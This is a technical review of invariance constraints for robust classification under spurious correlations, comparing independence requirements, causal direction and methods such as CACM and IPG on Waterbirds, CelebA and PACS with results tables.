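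Requiring independence only within each label does not cap accuracy this way. A perfect classifier predicts "waterbird" for every waterbird and no landbird on either background, so it meets the requirement exactly. A classifier that follows the background has a gap of 1 between backgrounds within each label, so it fails the requirement. Makar and colleagues' reweighting also avoids the cap.

### How the causal direction decides

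Within-label independence is not always the right constraint. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* shows that counterfactual invariance implies different independence conditions depending on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

For example, a disease causes the signs that a radiologist looks for on a scan. The signs may correlate with the scanner because sicker patients go to a particular hospital, but that correlation disappears among patients with the same diagnosis, so within-label independence is the correct constraint.

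The rule can reverse when the features cause the label. The paper's example is a program that predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, with the review's sentiment as the nuisance. People who buy books may write more positive reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily, so sentiment and votes correlate through a common cause. Good writing, the stable feature, need not be related to sentiment overall. But among reviews with the same number of votes, a negative review probably had to be better written to get them. Requiring independence within each label would penalise a classifier for recognising good writing, so the correct constraint is overall independence. The cap on accuracy still applies, but a classifier that uses only the stable features loses no accuracy to it, because it already satisfies overall independence.

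Photographs can fit either description. A bird's species determines its shape, but an annotator's label may depend on what the picture happens to show.

The paper tested both penalties on text, with a language model as the classifier. In one test, the label was a review's score, which causes the text, and altered forms of the words "the" and "a" carried an artificial nuisance. Changing the nuisance reversed 1.4% of predictions under the best within-label penalty and 2.8% under the best overall penalty. A strong overall penalty also reduced accuracy severely. On unaltered reviews, with the product category as the label and sentiment as the nuisance, the overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment. This may be because, as in the bird example, a classifier that recognises the label can lower the overall penalty by treating the nuisance as evidence against the label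 it usually accompanies.

Enforcing even the correct independence can discard useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and readers in every environment may prefer longer reviews. A classifier invariant to sentiment must then ignore the part of length that sentiment affects, even though that part would help predict the label in every environment. The paper proves that the best invariant classifier also has the lowest worst-case loss across shifts in the link between nuisance and label, but only under further conditions. One is that the features the nuisance affects add no further information about the label. Another is that each value of the nuisance occurs with more than one label, which is false for Waterbirds-100.

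### No single independence suits every shift

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) extend this analysis to several nuisance attributes at once. They distinguish four relations between nuisance and label, and work out which independence condition the stable features satisfy under each.

| Relation of nuisance to label | Stable features cause the label | Label causes the stable features |
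|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | overall or within label | overall or within label |
| Label influences nuisance | within label | within label |
| Common cause | overall | within label |
| Selection of the data | within label | within label |

They first prove that a classifier must satisfy every independence that the stable features satisfy. If it violates one, some change in the nuisance-label link will change its loss. No entry in the middle column is correct in all four rows, so an algorithm that always enforces the same independence will enforce the wrong one for some dataset and cannot keep the same loss under every shift. This is true even with a single nuisance attribute.

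The impossibility arises only in the middle column. When the label causes the stable features, within-label independence is correct in every row, so an engineer who knows the causal direction can use that one requirement throughout. In both columns, if the environments contain different mixes of stable features, the comparison must also be made within each environment.

Data can show whether the nuisance and the label are correlated, but telling the other three relations apart generally requires knowing how the images were collected. Kaur and colleagues place Waterbirds in the second row because its designers chose each background according to the bird. They treat the hospital in Camelyon17 as unrelated to the label, and the region in a satellite image dataset as sharing a common cause with the label.

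Their method, CACM, takes the relation as an input, looks up the correct independence constraint and enforces it with an MMD penalty. They tested it on digits, small NORB (photographs of toys in five categories) and Waterbirds. The table gives test accuracy, or worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. The 15 baselines include ERM.

| Test set and nuisance | ERM (%) | Best of 15 baselines (%) | CACM (%) |
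|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits, colour and rotation | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys, viewing angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys, lighting and viewing angle | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

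CACM had no real lead for rotation or viewing angle, which were unrelated to the label. It had large leads for colour and lighting, partly because it received more information than the baselines, which had only the environments. On Waterbirds with background alone, every method had the background labels, and CACM led by 6 points. But GroupDRO scored only 70.4% there, compared with the 91.0% that *Inference Dynamics* reports, so the baselines may have been far from their best.

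A better-controlled test kept the method and the toy images fixed and changed only the independence requirement. Accuracy under changed lighting was 72.7% with overall independence, 76.2% with independence within each environment, 79.7% within each label, and 85.4% within each combination of label and environment. The last requirement is the correct one because the environments contained different toys. The others still beat ERM's 65.5%, so a wrong requirement can help if the penalty is weak enough. But as the penalty coefficient rose from 1 to 100, accuracy with independence within each environment fell below 40%, while accuracy with the correct requirement barely changed.

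Kaur and colleagues chose settings on validation images that resembled the test set, which few engineers could do. Their image experiments also don't include a nuisance that shares a cause with the label. They tested that case only on synthetic data, where overall independence did better, as the theory predicts.

### When the pairs change more than the nuisance

Invariant pairs remove the need to choose which independence to enforce, because they show directly which change should not matter. How much they hurt the classifier depends on how cleanly the editing isolates the nuisance, as Surner and colleagues' results on three datasets illustrate. Their method, IPG, shortens the task update whenever too many pairs disagree.

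On ColoredMNIST, the images in each pair differ only in colour. IPG's accuracy on reversed colours was 72.8%, compared with 16.1% for ERM and 73.1% for a network trained on grey digits. IRM reached 66.9%, and NCM, which projects out directions found from pairs, reached 69.3%. Most of the remaining errors come from the dataset's label noise. With clean labels throughout, IPG scored 97.5%.

Waterbirds-100 pairs are also fairly clean, because the editor can cut out the bird and replace the background. The table includes a reversed task, where the background is the label and the bird is the nuisance. GALS is Petryk and colleagues' language-guided method, and EPG uses bounding boxes to direct the network's attention. For each task, the table reports whichever of three EPG versions has the highest worst-group accuracy.

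| Method | Birds, average (%) | Birds, worst group (%) | Backgrounds, average (%) | Backgrounds, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 62.7 |
| EPG | 78.1 | 56.1 | 82.6 | 63.9 |
| GALS | 79.7 | 56.7 | 86.8 | 72.9 |
| IPG, 124 pairs | 89.5 | 86.3 | 93.0 | 86.7 |

IPG's lead of almost 30 points over GALS is impressive, but Surner and colleagues took the baseline figures from other papers, and neither GALS nor EPG used the pairs. Since the pairs supply the missing groups, the result shows the value of the pairs more than that of IPG's way of using them.

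On CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the nuisance is gender, IPG did much less well:

| Method | Extra information in training | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| LfF | none | 86.0 | 70.6 |
| IPG | 1,208 pairs | 90.8 | 74.7 |
| JTT | none | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| EvA-E | none | 88.7 | 82.7 |
| GroupDRO | nuisance labels | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DKT | nuisance labels | 94.6 | 92.3 |

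IPG's worst-group accuracy was 27 points higher than ERM's, but its average accuracy was 4 points lower. GroupDRO did better than IPG on both measures, so a classifier can rely less on gender without losing that much average accuracy.

Surner and colleagues attribute the gap to the image pairs, which they made by using an image generator to change each person's gender while keeping the hair colour. Gender and hairstyle are hard to separate in a realistic portrait, so the edit often changes both. They discarded pairs in which the generator had changed the hair colour, failed to change the gender, or altered accessories, skin tone or head pose too much, but subtler changes remained. Each pair also combines a real photograph with a generated image, so the network learns to ignore that difference as well. Making the network treat both pictures alike may suppress features that help it recognise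 hair.

An experiment with digits confirms that pair quality matters. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 67.2% when each pair consisted of two different images of the same digit, matched by a network trained on grey digits, and to 62.6% when images of the same digit were paired at random. On CelebA, adding pairs raised accuracy from 67.5% with 40 pairs to 74.7% with 1,208, but it cannot correct a change that the generator makes in every pair.

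#### How strict the threshold should be

The next table shows how accuracy varied with $\tau$, IPG's threshold for disagreement between pair members. For Waterbirds-100 and CelebA, accuracy is the worst-group score. The step fraction $\alpha$ is 0.1 unless a column gives another value. Standard deviations are over ten runs.

| Threshold | ColoredMNIST (%) | Waterbirds-100 (%) | CelebA (%) | CelebA, $\alpha=0.9$ (%) |
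|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.9 ± 9.0 | 81.0 ± 1.9 | 68.9 ± 5.2 | 70.9 ± 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 33.2 ± 6.6 | 78.2 ± 0.8 | 68.4 ± 4.0 | 74.5 ± 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 15.3 ± 2.0 | 78.4 ± 1.1 | 71.7 ± 4.3 | 70.9 ± 3.7 |

A strict threshold was essential on ColoredMNIST and slightly better on Waterbirds-100. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues recommend a loose threshold of about 0.5, so that faulty pairs do not override useful features. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. At each step size, the CelebA results differ by less than one standard deviation. The run that scored 74.7% used a threshold of 0.001, so one disagreement among the 128 pairs in a batch was enough to restrain the task. The reversed Waterbirds task, whose pairs are clean, used a threshold of 0.5.

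Surner and colleagues also replaced IPG's adaptive scaling with a plain sum of the task loss and the disagreement loss, using the same pairs. Accuracy was below ERM on ColoredMNIST (10.2%) and Waterbirds-100 (33.1%), but on CelebA it was 72.2%, close to IPG's 74.7%. This is one of the few comparisons between a fixed penalty and an adaptive method with identical information. It is weaker evidence against penalties because they did not report a search over coefficients and the plain sum lacked the term that keeps the classes apart. Still, giving invariance strict priority brought little benefit on CelebA, the one dataset with unreliable pairs.

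### Raising the strength until accuracy collapses

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of objects from the same seven classes. A network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth, so style is the nuisance. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) penalised differences between the features of different styles within each class, and raised the penalty coefficient from zero to 10. They then tested whether a probe could identify the style from the features.

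| Coefficient | Difference between styles | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the new style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

At the largest coefficient, the probe's accuracy was close to the one in three expected from guessing, but the classifier was close to guessing too. The best classifier kept almost all the information about style. Its 2.5-point advantage comes from one split of the data and could be noise, and the reported accuracy is, oddly, exactly 89.24% at three different coefficients. The classifier's collapse at the largest coefficient is far too large to be noise.

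Nguyen and colleagues prove that under exact invariance, the best features cannot become more informative about the label as environments are added, because the features must match across every environment. Colour, for instance, may help to recognise an object in a photograph or a painting, but pencil sketches have none, so features that match across all three styles cannot include it.

In a test on rotated, coloured digits, a fixed number of training images was divided among 3 to 17 environments. As the number of environments grew, accuracy with a weak penalty on differences in feature statistics peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4%. With a coefficient 500 times as large, it peaked at 67.7% and ended at 59.8%. Some of the decline may instead have come from noisier statistics, because each environment had fewer images.

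One remedy is to require invariance only among environments, here image styles, that share a useful feature. The network has several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each image uses each expert. The penalty compares two styles mainly where the same expert handles both. Averaged over the four choices of test style, accuracy was 89.1% with no such penalty, 87.1% when every pair of styles had to match, and 89.0% when the router selected the pairs. Selective matching avoided the loss but did not improve accuracy by itself. Adding two terms that made the router's choices more decisive and better balanced raised accuracy to 90.9%.

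### Wrong level or wrong invariance?

An advocate of constraints can reply that in all these cases the engineer should have chosen a looser level or specified a better invariance. This is partly right, since Kaur et al. and Nguyen et al. used penalties throughout, and a badly chosen requirement does harm whether a constraint or a penalty enforces it. But choosing a looser level and specifying a better invariance correct different mistakes.

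In the bird example, overall independence with a level of 0.8 admits both the flawless classifier and one that ignores the bird, following the background on 90% of images and predicting the opposite class on the rest. This second classifier predicts "waterbird" on 90% of water pictures and 10% of land pictures, so its gap is also 0.8. Its accuracy is 82% in training but falls to 18% when the background agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A level loose enough to admit the flawless classifier therefore also admits the shortcut. Within-label independence admits the flawless classifier and excludes the shortcut even at a level of zero.

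A looser threshold is the right remedy when the invariance is correct but the measurement is noisy. If an ideal hair classifier would change its prediction on 5% of the edited portraits because the generator changed the hair, a threshold below 5% penalises correct predictions. Surner and colleagues advise starting with a threshold of zero and raising it only if the pairs might be misleading.

An engineer can often tell whether a constraint imposes the wrong invariance or is only too strict for errors in the pairs. They can train a reference classifier on images in which label and nuisance are unrelated, then measure how far it violates the constraint on data where the two agree at different rates. If the constraint requires overall independence, a flawless reference has a gap of $2a-1$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. The gap is 0.8 at 90% agreement, 0.4 at 70% and zero at 50%. A violation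 that grows with the correlation like this indicates the wrong invariance. Errors in the pairs would produce about the same disagreement at every rate, and a looser limit could allow for them.

Accuracy by group is another clue. A classifier that relies on the shortcut does worst on the rare groups. In the bird example, the classifier that satisfied overall independence did worst on the common groups, because it used the background in reverse. If accuracy falls equally on both backgrounds, the requirement is more likely to be removing features of the bird itself, just as Hong and colleagues' generic penalties removed real causes of the label.

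A sweep over strengths is more informative when it compares two requirements, as Kaur and colleagues' did, because accuracy can collapse at high strength even when the requirement is correct. In one of the text experiments in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, the within-label penalty was correct for the data, but too large a coefficient made the classifier give every input the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. The PACS sweep tested only one kind of requirement, so it cannot show whether a different one would have kept accuracy high at the same strength.

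For CelebA, the most useful experiment would improve the pairs and repeat the threshold sweep with enough runs to detect a difference of 3 points. The generator could produce both images in each pair, to remove the difference between real and generated images, and people could reject any pair in which the hair had changed. If the best threshold then moved towards zero, flaws in the original pairs had caused the loss of accuracy. If a strict threshold still reduced accuracy, invariance to gender itself removes features that help to identify hair colour.
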